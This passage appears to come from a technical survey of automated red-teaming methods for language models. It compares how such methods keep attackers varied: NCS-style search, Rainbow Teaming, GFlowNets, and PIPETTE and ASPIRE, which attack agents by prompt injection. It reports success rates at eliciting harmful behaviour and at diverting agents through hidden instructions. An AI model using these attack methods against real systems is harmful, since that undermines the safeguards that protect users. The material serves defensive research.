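Threads 1 and 2 are close together because they mostly find the same failures, however different their prompts are. Thread 3 is far from both.

The following loop builds this distance into NCS. It is a construction to show what such a method would involve, not a published algorithm.

1. Choose a list of failure labels, including "other" for failures that fit none of the rest. Start N attackers with different instructions.
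2. Have each attacker write m prompts. The target answers them, and the judge marks the failures.
3. Label each failure according to its apparent cause.
4. For each attacker, calculate the success rate and the share of its failures under each label. Add a small constant to every count so that no share is zero.
5. Propose a change to each attacker, such as new instructions or a training update, and repeat steps 2 to 4 with the changed version.
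6. Reject the change if the new success rate is below a set minimum. Otherwise apply the NCS acceptance rule, with f as the share of prompts that did not produce a failure and Corr as the distance to the nearest other thread's label shares.
7. Repeat from step 5 until the budget runs out. Then report every failure that any thread found, sorted by label.

For example, suppose thread 2 proposes a change that would give it the label shares of thread 3 in the table, with thread 1 as its nearest neighbour. The best success rate so far is 60%, and thread 2's rate would fall from 50% to 20%, so its shortfall would grow from 0.1 to 0.4. But the distance would grow from 0.06 to 0.86, so the shortfall divided by the distance would fall from about 1.6 to 0.5, and the thread would accept the change. If the search compared prompts instead, the distance might be about 5 both before and after, and the thread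 would reject the change.

The label shares have to cover failures only. If "no failure" counted as a label, an attacker that never succeeded would have a distance of 0.35 from one that succeeded half the time, and the penalty would reward the unsuccessful attacker for being different.

The loop also doesn't encourage variety within a failure mode. Each thread could keep rewording one prompt, as long as the threads' labels differed. That may be enough to identify the faults, but a developer who wants to train the target on the failures would need more varied examples.

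### Estimating the label shares

NCS can calculate distances between Gaussian threads without evaluating f, but failure labels are available only after the target has answered. If ten threads share 10,000 queries and each uses 50 prompts per round, each thread makes about 20 decisions. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, each thread made 30,000 decisions.

Fewer prompts per round would allow more decisions but make the shares less reliable. Two threads with the same chance of finding each of three equally common failure modes will rarely produce identical counts. With ten successes each and no constant added, their estimated distance would average about 0.07, more than the true distance between threads 1 and 2. With 100 successes each, it would average about 0.005, but at a success rate of 20%, 100 successes take 500 prompts, which would leave each thread only two rounds.

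Labelling errors reduce the distances between threads. If the labeller gives the correct label 80% of the time and each wrong label 10% of the time, the distance between threads 1 and 3 falls from 0.86 to 0.23, and the distance between threads 1 and 2 falls from 0.06 to 0.01. The data-processing inequality applies again, because the labeller applies the same random process to every thread's failures.

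The distance also depends on the number of labels. Merging modes 2 and 3 reduces the distance between threads 1 and 3 to 0.35. Splitting labels never reduces the distance, and van Erven and Harremoës show that sufficiently fine divisions bring it arbitrarily close to the distance between the original distributions. If every prompt had its own label, the search would again treat every rewording as new. Finer labels also require more data. With 20 equally common labels, two identical threads with 100 successes each would appear about 0.05 apart, ten times as far as with three labels.

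### Failures without a label

A red team most wants to find failures that nobody has seen, which have no labels yet. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) compares red-teaming to "searching for a vaguely described needle in a haystack full of different needles". In its procedure, the red team explores the target's behaviour, chooses labels, and then trains an attacker. The labels cover the kinds of failure that people noticed while exploring.

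In the loop, any other failure gets the label "other". The first thread to find many such failures moves away from the rest, as a red team would want. But if a second thread finds a different new failure, that failure gets the same label. The two threads then appear similar, and the penalty pushes both away from the new failures they found.

A developer could instead create labels during the search by clustering the failures, as Huang and colleagues do. The clusters may change as new failures arrive, so the developer would have to relabel the old failures before comparing threads. The clusters may also follow the topic or wording of the prompts rather than the cause of the failure. A thread could then gain distance by rewording its prompts, which the labels were meant to prevent.

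### When there is only one place to find failures

If the search can find only one failure mode, successful threads will all have nearly the same label shares. Any change that produces a few failures with different labels then greatly increases a thread's distance from the others, even if those failures are mistakes by the judge. The minimum success rate in step 6 guards against this only if it is well above the judge's error rate.

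If the minimum success rate is high, the loop may reject a change that reaches a rare failure mode, because the success rate there may start low and the attacker has had no chance to improve it. If the minimum is low, many threads may leave the productive area and find nothing, and the search could then do worse than independent restarts, as could happen in the five-mode example.

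## Red-teaming methods that discourage repetition

Researchers have developed several ways to stop automated attackers from repeating themselves. Each resembles some part of NCS, but none is NCS itself. The closest method penalises an attacker for writing prompts that earlier attackers would also have written.

### Penalising what earlier attackers would have written

Li and colleagues call their attackers investigators. An investigator receives a text, y, and has to write a prompt, x, that makes the target answer with exactly that text. Quite different prompts can work. To get the ending "over the lazy dog", for example, an investigator can ask the target to repeat the phrase or supply the first half of the sentence.

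Training starts with ordinary prompts and the target's answers to them, a million pairs in the main experiment, from which the investigator learns to predict the prompt given the answer. It then writes several prompts for each text, and a training method called direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the probability of the ones that work better. At this stage the investigator often settles on repetition. Li and colleagues therefore train further investigators, each starting again from the model that had seen only the ordinary prompts. The reward for investigator i is

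log T(y | x) − λ log pᵢ₋₁(x | y)

where T(y | x) is the target's probability of answering x with y, and pᵢ₋₁(x | y) is the probability that the earlier investigators would have written x for that text. After training, the new investigator qᵢ joins the earlier ones:

pᵢ = (1 − ηᵢ) pᵢ₋₁ + ηᵢ qᵢ

With ηᵢ = 1/i, which worked slightly better than giving later investigators more weight, p is the plain average of all investigators so far.

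Suppose a repetition prompt works with probability 0.9 and a continuation prompt with probability 0.5, and the earlier investigators were 200 times as likely to write the repetition prompt. The first part of the reward is higher for repetition by ln(0.9/0.5), or 0.59. The penalty is lower for continuation by λ × ln 200, or 5.3λ, so continuation gets the higher total reward if λ is above about 0.11. Li and colleagues set λ to 0.1, 0.5 or 2.0, depending on the task. They don't report a comparison with λ = 0, which would make the investigators independent restarts.

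### The Frank–Wolfe derivation

The penalty follows from a single objective for all the investigators together. For a combined distribution p, Li and colleagues maximise

expected log T(y | x) + β₁ H(p) − β₂ H(p, T)

H(p) is the entropy of p, and H(p, T) is the average of −log T(x), where T(x) is the probability that the target model assigns to the prompt itself as a piece of text. H(p, T) is large for gibberish, so the last term keeps the prompts readable. Since KL(p, T) = H(p, T) − H(p), the objective equals

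[expected log T(y | x) + (β₁ − β₂) H(p)] − β₂ KL(p, T)

Frank–Wolfe optimisation, which dates from 1956, breaks a problem like this into easier ones. It replaces the part in square brackets with a linear approximation at the current p, finds the distribution q that would be best if the approximation were exact, and moves p part of the way towards q. The slope of the bracketed part with respect to p(x | y) is

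log T(y | x) − (β₁ − β₂)(log p(x | y) + 1)

The 1 has the same effect on every prompt, so it doesn't change which q is best. The rest is the investigator's reward, with λ = β₁ − β₂. DPO already includes a KL term of the kind that remains, so it can approximately solve each step. (The paper's pseudocode passes λ to DPO as the weight of that term, but the derivation requires β₂.)

Apart from the KL term, this is the objective of Le Minh and colleagues, who add the entropy of a mixture to its expected score. It has a definite best solution, unlike the NCNES objective, which usually has no maximum. Solving for it shows that the best p writes each prompt with probability proportional to

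T(y | x)^(1/β₁) × T(x)^(β₂/β₁)

With the main experiment's values, β₁ = 0.6 and β₂ = 0.1, a prompt that is twice as likely to work as an equally fluent one should appear about three times as often. Li and colleagues describe their method as approximating Bayesian posterior sampling, but the solution is exactly the posterior only when β₁ and β₂ are both 1, which makes λ zero and removes the penalty.

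Each new investigator probably overshoots this solution. If DPO solved its step exactly, it would multiply a prompt's probability by 10^(λ/β₂), which is 100,000 with these values, for each tenfold decrease in the prompt's probability under the earlier investigators. Averaging the investigators corrects for this overshoot.

### What changed from one investigator to the next

The overshoot appears in the main experiment, where the investigators had to elicit 4,096 passages of ordinary web-style text. The score is the log-probability of eliciting the passage, so values closer to zero are better.

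| | Average score | Best of 25 prompts | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | −1.229 | −0.844 | 0.897 |
| Investigator 1 (no penalty) | −0.922 | −0.621 | 0.400 |
| Investigator 2 | −1.406 | −1.067 | 2.578 |
| Investigator 3 | −1.255 | −0.885 | 1.662 |
| Investigator 4 | −1.015 | −0.599 | 1.088 |
| All four combined | −1.150 | −0.528 | 1.432 |

The second investigator had six times the entropy of the first but did worse than the model before DPO. The next two recovered most of the lost performance. When Li and colleagues continued to nine investigators, the score improved little after the fourth and entropy slowly declined. The best evidence for the penalty is the "best of 25" column, where the combined set beats each individual investigator with the same number of prompts, apparently because different passages responded to different strategies.

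The entropy column is less informative. The average of −log p(x) over the prompts of a new investigator q equals H(q) + KL(q, p), so the penalty rewards an investigator both for being varied and for differing from its predecessors. The table measures only the variety within each investigator. The combined figure, 1.432, is the average of the four investigators' figures and would be the same even if they all used the same strategies.

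Li and colleagues also tried to elicit 574 harmful strings and 50 harmful behaviours. The success rates are the share of test goals for which at least one of 25 prompts worked.

| | Strings: success | Strings: entropy | Behaviours: success | Behaviours: entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 2.6% | 0.35 | 42% | 0.33 |
| Investigator 1 | 98.8% | 0.11 | 98% | 0.30 |
| Investigator 2 | 95.3% | 0.48 | 88% | 0.29 |
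| Investigator 3 | 97.6% | 0.64 | 80% | 0.39 |
| Investigator 4 | 98.1% | 1.70 | 86% | 0.55 |
| All combined | 97.7% | 3.42 | 98% | 2.08 |

The penalty lowered the success rate very little on strings and by 10 to 18 percentage points on behaviours. The combined entropy for strings is puzzling because it is 2.7 above the average of the four distributions, and mixing them equally can add at most ln 4, about 1.4. The combined figure may come from different versions of the investigators. Fully trained investigators sometimes had too little entropy to be useful for the penalty, so Li and colleagues calculated it from an earlier stage of training. Low entropy probably weakens the penalty because an investigator that always writes one sentence assigns almost no probability to a slight rewording of it, so the rewording goes unpenalised.

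Higher entropy did not always mean new strategies. The paper's example prompts for strings all ask the target to return the string, and the later ones are padded with repeated words.

In a third test, the investigators had to make the target endorse common misconceptions. With 25 prompts per misconception, the first investigator succeeded on 83.7% and the combined set on 85.2%. Pooling 25 prompts from each of three investigators raised the success rate to 93% but used three times as many prompts, and there is no figure for 75 prompts from the first investigator alone. On a similar test with descriptions of disordered behaviour, the first investigator reached 80.6% and the combined set 80.7%. Both tests used the weakest penalty, λ = 0.1.

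Li and colleagues train their investigators one after another, so two of them cannot move to the same area at the same time, as NCS threads can. The penalty also still applies to a strategy after the investigator that found it has finished training, whereas NCS does not record the areas its threads have left. But sequential training takes longer, and only the later investigators adapt to the others. The first learns the easiest strategy, and the penalty then discourages later investigators from using it, even if one of them would have used it better.

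### Penalising similarity to a fixed set of attacks

Training can also reduce an attacker's reward when its prompts are close in meaning to existing attacks. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) tested this penalty on an 8-billion-parameter attacker that receives its goals in ordinary language. Without the penalty, training raised the share of its prompts that succeeded on familiar kinds of goal from 34% to 85%, but made its successful attacks slightly less varied.

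Attacks collected from the untrained model served as a reference set. During training, each new attack earned two equally weighted rewards, one for succeeding and one for having a low average cosine similarity to the reference attacks.

With Qwen3-8B as the target and one pass through the training data, the penalty slightly reduced success on goals from the training data but increased it on new goals. The successful attacks also became more varied than the untrained model's. With Gemma-3-12b as the target and three passes, training collapsed and the attacker hardly ever succeeded. Padmakumar and colleagues could not explain the collapse. They ran each setting once and did not try other weights for the penalty.

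The attacker's update rule is one possible cause. Padmakumar and colleagues used the same kind of update as Tava, in which a group of attempts that all fail normally has no effect. The penalty gives those failures slightly different rewards, and dividing by the group's standard deviation turns even tiny differences into full-sized weights. If five failed attempts have similarities to the reference set of 0.40, 0.41, 0.42, 0.43 and 0.44, the first gets a weight above +1 and the last a weight below −1. An attacker that has stopped succeeding would then learn only to produce attempts that differ from the reference set, which would make success even less likely.

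The penalty also leaves out a central part of NCS, because it compares an attack with fixed references and not with what other threads, or the attacker itself, are currently writing. Varying the references doesn't help, because the average cosine similarity to a set of unit vectors equals the similarity to their average, so thousands of references act like a single point to avoid. An attacker could satisfy the penalty by moving away from that point and then writing the same prompt every time. Variety increased in the successful run, but Padmakumar and colleagues read the attacks and could not identify any new features that the penalty had introduced.

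### Reserving a place for each kind of prompt

Archive methods avoid distances altogether. They divide prompts into categories and keep the best prompt found in each, so a new prompt competes only with the current holder of its category. Most are based on MAP-Elites, an optimisation method from 2015. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, applied it to red-teaming with a grid of ten risk categories and ten attack styles. Each round has five steps:

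1. Pick a prompt at random from the archive as the parent, and pick a different cell to fill, with a preference for cells whose current prompts are weak.
2. Have a language model rewrite the parent to fit the new cell's risk category and then its style.
3. Discard the result if its wording is too close to the parent's.
4. Send it to the target, and have a judge compare the answer with the one that the cell's current prompt drew.
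5. Keep whichever prompt drew the more unsafe answer.

After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the 100 prompts in the archive succeeded against two Llama models, and 98% against two less robust models.

Samvelyan and colleagues compared the method with two simpler versions. One ignored the archive and wrote each prompt from scratch, while the other improved the prompt in each cell without borrowing from other cells. The full method had a higher success rate than both. The second version closely resembles independent threads, each confined to its own cell, so its lower success rate shows that sharing information helped. However, an NCS thread uses the other threads' positions to avoid them, while a cell in the archive borrows prompts that worked elsewhere. Borrowing makes cells easier to fill, but it can also spread one successful idea across the whole grid.

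Later methods change how the archive is organized or what it keeps. *RainbowPlus* (2025) keeps every good enough prompt in each cell, where Rainbow Teaming keeps only one. Shelar and Desell replace the grid with species, which are groups of prompts with similar text. *T-MAP* (2026), which tests AI agents, warns that filling an archive is not a definitive measure of diversity. It separately measures how much the agents' actions vary and how much the prompts differ in wording and meaning.

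### Several attackers with separate territories

The archive method most like NCS trains several attackers at once. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses a grid of 154 cells, one for each combination of 14 risk categories and 11 attack styles, and divides the styles among four attackers. In each training step, every attacker picks a cell from its own share and writes a prompt for it. The reward is the product of three numbers between 0 and 1: how unsafe the answer is, how likely the answer is to belong to the chosen risk category, and how likely the prompt is to have the chosen style. If the first two are 0.9 and 0.8, a prompt that scores 0.9 for style gets a reward of 0.65, and one that scores 0.1 gets 0.07.

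Wang and colleagues redistribute the styles among the attackers every 400 steps. The attackers take turns, and each gets the remaining style that it already produces most often. Attackers therefore specialise in what they do well, and no two share a style. This separates them without the need to calculate distances.

The method was compared with reinforcement learning that rewards only successful attacks, Rainbow Teaming, and a GFlowNet, which trains one attacker to write prompts with probability proportional to their reward.

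| Share of cells filled | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 40% | 66% | 46% |
| Success alone | 58% | 58% | 68% |
| One GFlowNet attacker | 74% | 75% | 80% |
| Four attackers with assigned styles | 96% | 98% | 98% |

A cell counts as filled even if its best prompt fails, so 96% is not a success rate. Wang and colleagues also add up the safety judge's scores over all cells. On the Llama model, the scores total 102.2 for the four attackers and 80.2 for the single GFlowNet attacker. Both average about 0.7 per filled cell, so the four attackers filled more cells but didn't find stronger attacks on average. Results on the other two targets are similar.

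Much of the coverage may come from telling the attacker what to write. An attacker trained to follow a requested category and style, but without reinforcement learning, filled 75 to 83% of the cells. In a smaller experiment, several attackers without assigned styles did better than a single one, adding an archive of past attacks improved the results further, and requesting particular cells improved them again. All methods had the same number of evaluations. With the full method, doubling the number of attackers from four to eight left coverage on Gemma at 98%.

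The training reward and the coverage measure use the same grid, which favours the method. The ranking stayed the same when a different model relabelled the styles afterwards, so the result doesn't depend on one judge's labels, though it still depends on the choice of grid. Wang and colleagues divide the grid by style, so all four attackers work on every risk category and differ in how they write their prompts. Two styles may exploit the same fault in the target.

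In *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety*, Mitra (2026) evolves descriptions of attacks instead of their text. Each description combines one of six main strategies with one of six ways of encoding the message, and a program turns it into a prompt. The search sorts attacks into a grid of 216 cells, one for each combination of strategy, encoding and one of six ranges of prompt length. It filled 36 cells and added no new ones after about 20 of 30 generations. There are also 36 pairs of strategy and encoding, so if each pair mostly produces prompts of one length, the search may have run out of pairs.

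Mitra's judge checked for refusal phrases and misclassified about 12% of a sample of 50 answers. Against one of the four targets, the best prompts for all six strategies got the score for an ambiguous answer. The archive still filled up, but it had no successful attacks to build on. A similarity penalty has the same weakness if none of the threads' attacks succeed, because it can make the threads different without guiding them toward failures.

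### Sampling in proportion to reward

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, encourages variety by changing the goal of training. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes the most rewarding prompt as likely as possible, while a GFlowNet aims to write each prompt x with probability

π(x) = R(x) / Z

where R(x) is its reward and Z is the sum of the rewards of all possible prompts. If only three prompts existed, with rewards of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, an attacker that maximises reward could write the first one every time. A perfectly trained GFlowNet would write them 37.5%, 37.5% and 25% of the time.

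Nobody can add up the rewards of all possible prompts, so the usual training method learns an estimate of Z along with the attacker and minimises

(log Z + log π(x) − log R(x))²

*Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) identifies this estimate as a source of instability. If the estimate is too low, for instance, the formula makes every sampled prompt seem too rare, so training raises the probability of prompts the attacker already writes and lowers the probability of those it hasn't tried.

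Their solution is to compare prompts in pairs, which removes Z:

[log (π(x₁) / π(x₂)) − log (R(x₁) / R(x₂))]²

A prompt with three times the reward of another should be three times as likely. Averaged over pairs, this loss is twice the variance of log π(x) − log R(x). It is zero only when that difference is the same for all prompts, so the probabilities are proportional to the rewards. The method also ignores pairs with nearly equal rewards, where the difference in reward may be noise, and gives almost no reward to prompts whose seven least likely tokens are too improbable on average. This last rule filters out gibberish, which sometimes gets moderate scores from the safety judge.

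Kwon and colleagues had each method write 1,024 prompts for a small Qwen model and repeated the experiment three times. A prompt succeeded if the judge scores for five answers averaged above 0.5. They clustered the successful prompts by embedding similarity and counted each cluster as one unique attack.

| | Attack success rate (prompts) | Unique attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning for success alone | 91.7% | 3 |
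| Ordinary GFlowNet | 93.75% | 17.7 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.55% | 134 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 7.36% | 75.3 |

The ordinary GFlowNet collapsed, with a Self-BLEU of 0.98 and a vocabulary of only about 78 words, compared with 1,521 for Stable-GFlowNet. Ordinary GFlowNets don't always collapse. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, one with a different attacker and training data filled about three quarters of a 154-cell grid.

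The gibberish filter accounted for about half of the improvement over the ordinary GFlowNet. The usual safeguard against gibberish multiplies the reward by a reference model's probability of the prompt, which keeps the attacker close to what that model would write. With this safeguard, the ordinary GFlowNet found 14 unique attacks in these tests. Replacing the safeguard with the filter raised the number to 67. Comparing prompts in pairs then raised it to 108, and ignoring nearly equal pairs raised it to 121. Replacing the estimate of Z with a batch average or median worked about as well as comparing pairs, finding 106 and 110 unique attacks respectively.

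### How the count depends on the clustering

The number of unique attacks also depends on how the experimenter groups them. Kwon and colleagues applied three clustering algorithms (HDBSCAN, Louvain and a greedy method) to the same sets of successful prompts. The greedy method, which they used for their main results, starts a new cluster when a prompt is not similar enough to the existing clusters. Louvain finds groups in a network of similar prompts.

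| | Successful prompts | Greedy | HDBSCAN | Louvain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-GFlowNet | 976 | 107 | 81 | 88 |
| Ordinary GFlowNet | 962 | 15 | 18 | 15 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 79 | 78 | 8 | 78 |

Stable-GFlowNet comes first in every column and finds 4.5 to 7 times as many clusters as the ordinary version. Its lead over Jailbreak-R1 depends much more on the clustering method. Stable-GFlowNet found 1.4 times as many kinds of attack by greedy clustering but ten times as many by HDBSCAN, because HDBSCAN discards isolated prompts and almost all of Jailbreak-R1's successes were isolated. If its successes continued to be distinct, Jailbreak-R1 would need only about 1,800 prompts to match Stable-GFlowNet's 134 unique attacks. However, each Jailbreak-R1 prompt takes more computation, because the model has 8 billion parameters and Stable-GFlowNet's attacker has 1.5 billion. Kwon and colleagues did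 not retrain Jailbreak-R1 for this target.

Stable-GFlowNet's prompts are less varied than Jailbreak-R1's by average embedding distance (0.48 against 0.80). An attacker can find many clusters but still write most of its prompts in a few of them, which keeps the average distance low. Rainbow Teaming's results are harder to use because the paper reports its success rate as 66% in one place and 38 out of 1,024 prompts in another.

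Kwon and colleagues also ran a test that did not depend on clustering. They trained the target to refuse the attacks that one method had found, then attacked it with another method. The target still failed on 22.5% of Stable-GFlowNet's prompts after training on the ordinary GFlowNet's attacks, but on only 0.03% of the ordinary GFlowNet's prompts after training on Stable-GFlowNet's attacks. The wider set of attacks therefore led to a more general repair.

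Ozcam, Onen and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets*, found a smaller gain in variety. They trained an attacker first on example attacks, then with GFlowNet training, and finally on its own successful attacks. After the last two stages, the share of prompts that succeeded rose from 8% to 79%, and the average similarity between prompts fell from 0.62 to 0.54. Unlike the attackers that Tava trained for success alone, this one became much more successful without its prompts becoming less varied, but Ozcam and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts were still very similar.

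### What GFlowNets share with NCS

A GFlowNet trains a single attacker, so there are no parallel search threads to keep apart. Stable-GFlowNet compares the rewards and probabilities of pairs of prompts during training, but not their similarity, so two nearly identical prompts should both be likely if their rewards are high. The nearest equivalent to the NCS penalty is the admission rule for the memory that Kwon and colleagues use in training. The memory holds up to 1,000 high-reward prompts, whose cosine similarity to one another must be below 0.4. A third of each training batch comes from this memory, so the attacker repeatedly trains on a varied set of successful prompts.

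Even a perfectly trained GFlowNet would not find every failure mode equally often. It samples each mode in proportion to the total reward of the prompts in that mode, so modes with many failing prompts dominate. Suppose the calendar assistant has 1,000 failing prompts caused by badly cut dates for every one caused by a stale year, all with the same reward. The GFlowNet would write about one stale-year prompt in every 1,001 attempts, and would have a 36% chance of writing none in 1,024. An archive with a cell for each fault would reserve a cell for stale-year prompts, but only if the developer already knew to include that fault.

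## Why different prompts need not be different failures

Any method that discourages repetition needs a measure of difference, and an attacker can sometimes score well on that measure by rewording what it already does. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports this in attackers that target agents, language models that carry out tasks with tools such as email. An agent has to read text from outsiders, where an attacker can hide instructions.

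### More successes, weaker repair

He et al. studied two attackers trained by reinforcement learning, RL-Hammer and PISmith. RL-Hammer's developers had tried rewarding it for low word overlap or high embedding distance between its attacks. PISmith gets a token-entropy bonus, which shrinks once the attacker succeeds often enough. None of these rewards measures whether an attack uses a new strategy, meaning a new way of getting the agent to drop its user's task. RL-Hammer's developers reported that it earned the variety rewards by changing wording and letter case or adding irrelevant text, while its strategy stayed the same.

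PISmith and RL-Hammer each trained for 250 steps against the same small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's goal. PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the pairs and RL-Hammer on 33.39%. He et al. then used each attacker's successful attacks to train a copy of the model to resist them, and tested both copies on 40 new pairs with three attack methods not used in the training. The strongest of the three methods succeeded on 47.5% of the new pairs against the copy trained with reinforcement learning on PISmith's attacks, and on 27.5% against the copy trained the same way on RL-Hammer's. PISmith had supplied more attacks to train on, 7,132 compared with RL-Hammer's 4,282.

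These rates correspond to 19 and 11 of the 40 pairs. The standard error of the difference is about 11 percentage points if the two tests are treated as independent, so chance could explain much of the 20-point gap. He and colleagues made three more comparisons, using a second model and a second training method, supervised fine-tuning. The results differed by only one or two pairs, and PISmith's attacks gave better protection in one case. A high success rate in training therefore doesn't guarantee a good repair, but the experiment is too small to show that it usually leads to a worse one.

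### A reward for strategies not yet covered

PIPETTE's own attacker earns an extra reward for successful attacks whose strategy is new. The reward depends on a "dictionary" of the strategies found so far:

1. A language model reads each successful attack and describes how it diverts the agent, leaving out the particular task.
2. An encoder turns the descriptions into vectors, and an algorithm looks for 32 basic vectors, called primitives, that can be combined to reproduce them.
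3. When a new attack succeeds, a program selects the five primitives that contribute most to its description. A grader model rates how completely they explain the attack, on a scale that runs from 0 to 1 after conversion.
4. The attacker receives a reward of 1 minus this rating. A failed attack gets nothing, however new it is.

In the second step, the algorithm minimises

½ ‖X − DΓ‖² + α ‖Γ‖₁

where the columns of X are the descriptions, the columns of D are the primitives, and Γ holds the weights that combine them. The first term is the error in reproducing the descriptions. The second is the sum of the sizes of the weights, which encourages the algorithm to use only a few primitives for each description.

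If the dictionary's explanation of a successful attack is rated 0.75, the attacker's reward is 0.25. Every 25 steps, the program rebuilds the dictionary from the earlier descriptions and any new ones rated below 0.5. The attacker therefore gains little by returning to a strategy that is already in the dictionary, whereas NCS keeps no such record of earlier strategies.

The similarity penalty that Padmakumar and colleagues tested could reward failed attempts for being different. Requiring success also avoids this problem, because all the coverage rewards are zero if every attempt in a group fails. If every attempt succeeds, the ordinary reward no longer distinguishes between them, but the coverage reward still favours the least familiar strategy.

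| | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE's attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-4B** | | | |
| Training pairs with at least one success | 33% | 69% | 71% |
| Strongest unseen attack after reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Strongest unseen attack after supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | | | |
| Training pairs with at least one success | 25% | 27% | 41% |
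| Strongest unseen attack after reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Strongest unseen attack after supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

Training on the attacks that PIPETTE's attacker found gave the best protection in all four settings. The models trained on these attacks also had the highest completion rate on ordinary tasks in three of the settings and were one percentage point behind the best in the fourth, so the protection did not come from giving up on tasks.

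He and colleagues also tested how well each attacker's dictionary explained attacks from an unseen method. The average rating reached about 0.60 on Qwen and 0.77 on Llama for PIPETTE's attacker, but levelled off at about 0.20 and 0.35 for RL-Hammer. For PISmith it stagnated or fell. The fall is unexpected because each dictionary drew on all of the attacker's successes up to that point, so the number of strategies among them could not shrink. He and colleagues suspect that frequent strategies came to dominate the dictionary. If so, a low rating may mean that an attacker used a strategy rarely, rather than never. The researchers did not check the grader's ratings against human judgments.

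He and colleagues did not run PIPETTE's attacker without the coverage reward, which is the biggest gap in the evidence. They acknowledge that its sampling differed from that of the other two attackers. It drew 12 training pairs per step while the others drew four, so it visited each pair about five times on average, compared with fewer than two for the others. That difference alone could have produced a more varied set of attacks.

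### Embedding distance mostly measures the request

Many researchers rewarded embedding distance before they rewarded strategies. Wang and colleagues object that prompts with varied embeddings need not vary in attack style or risk category. In *CoFiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured why this can happen. They combined 50 harmful goals with strategies from two lists, had a language model write a prompt for each combination, and compared the prompts using two encoders.

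| What two prompts have in common | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Goal and strategy | 0.68–0.72 |
| Goal only | 0.55–0.65 |
| Strategy only | 0.35–0.40 |

Changing the strategy lowered the similarity by about 0.1, while changing the goal lowered it by about 0.3. An attacker that applies one strategy to 50 goals will therefore look more varied than one that tries many strategies on a single goal.

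Song and colleagues correct for this by removing information about the goal from the vectors before comparing them. The correction considerably changed the ranking of ten attack methods. On one set of goals, Jailbreak-R1 fell from second place to eighth. The correction removes only information that a linear formula could recover, so some information about the goal may remain.

Tava avoided the problem by comparing only attacks on the same goal and averaging the results over goals. A change of topic therefore can't explain the loss of variety in those runs. But even for a single goal, strategy has only a modest effect on embedding distance, so rewording an attack can still change the measure when the strategy stays the same.

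### Counting by category

A more direct approach is to define categories and count how many contain a failure. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks on agents by their consequence, the method of injection, and where the agent reads the injected text. It counts each combination with at least one successful attack as a vulnerability. One version of the system concentrated on following up promising attacks. It succeeded in 45.5% of its tests and found 24 vulnerabilities. Another version concentrated on trying new kinds of attack, and it found 81 even though only 40.0% of its tests succeeded.

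They also measure how evenly the vulnerabilities are spread, using two indices from ecology. If a share pₖ falls into category k, and there are K categories, the indices are

normalised Shannon entropy = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ / ln K

Gini–Simpson index = 1 − Σₖ pₖ²

The first measure ranges from 0, when all cases are in one category, to 1, when they are spread evenly across all categories. The second is the probability that two cases drawn at random with replacement belong to different categories. Its maximum is 1 − 1/K, where K is the number of categories.

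The calendar assistant's three faults show how the indices behave.

| Failures per fault | Shannon | Gini–Simpson |
|---|---|---|
| 28, 2, 0 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| 50, 50, 0 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 49, 49, 2 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| 10, 10, 10 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 100, 10, 10 | 0.52 | 0.29 |

Finding two cases of a third fault raises the Shannon index by 0.08 and the Gini–Simpson index by only 0.02, so the Shannon index is more sensitive to rare faults. Both indices can fall when a search finds more failures, which is a drawback for red-teaming. The last search found everything the one above it found, plus 90 more cases of the first fault, yet both of its indices are roughly half as large. He, Mitra and colleagues reduce this problem by counting each combination once, however often it succeeds.

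In their results, the two attacker models differed more in the variety of consequences than in the variety of methods, which a single figure for variety would have hidden. The Shannon index for consequences was 0.90 with Gemini-3.7-Flash as the attacker and 0.59 with the smaller Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite. For methods, it was about 0.77 with both.

Categories are easy to reproduce, but they describe the attack and its result rather than the fault. If an agent obeys any instruction it reads, that one fault can appear in many combinations of consequence, method and place. A count of 81 may therefore represent far fewer faults.

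### Counting clusters

Clustering doesn't require a list of categories in advance. In *ProbeLLM*, Huang and colleagues clustered the failures of 12 models and found that models with higher error rates had more clusters (correlation 0.864). They take this to mean that weaker models fail in more varied ways, and that the cluster count reflects real variety rather than being a product of the method.

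A simpler explanation is that each model was asked 500 generated questions, so a model with a higher error rate contributed more failures to the clustering. HDBSCAN leaves isolated cases out of its clusters, so a fault with two failures may go unnoticed until there are enough to form a cluster. The search also moved to new topics by design, which would spread out any model's failures.

The published figures for four of the models allow a rough check.

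| Target | Failures in 500 questions | Clusters | Clusters per 100 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 209 | 10 | 4.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 293 | 11 | 3.8 |
| Ministral 14B | 325 | 18 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 400 | 19 | 4.8 |

Llama had nearly twice as many clusters as DeepSeek, but it also had nearly twice as many failures, which may explain the difference. Ministral had 64% more clusters than Claude but only 11% more failures. That difference is harder to explain by the number of failures and may reflect real variety.

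The same caution applies to changes over time. From GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5.2, the number of clusters fell from 16 to 5, which Huang and colleagues interpret as whole categories of error disappearing. But the average error rate also fell, from 75% to 29%. If each model answered the usual 400 questions, the number of clusters per 100 failures fell only from 5.3 to 4.4.

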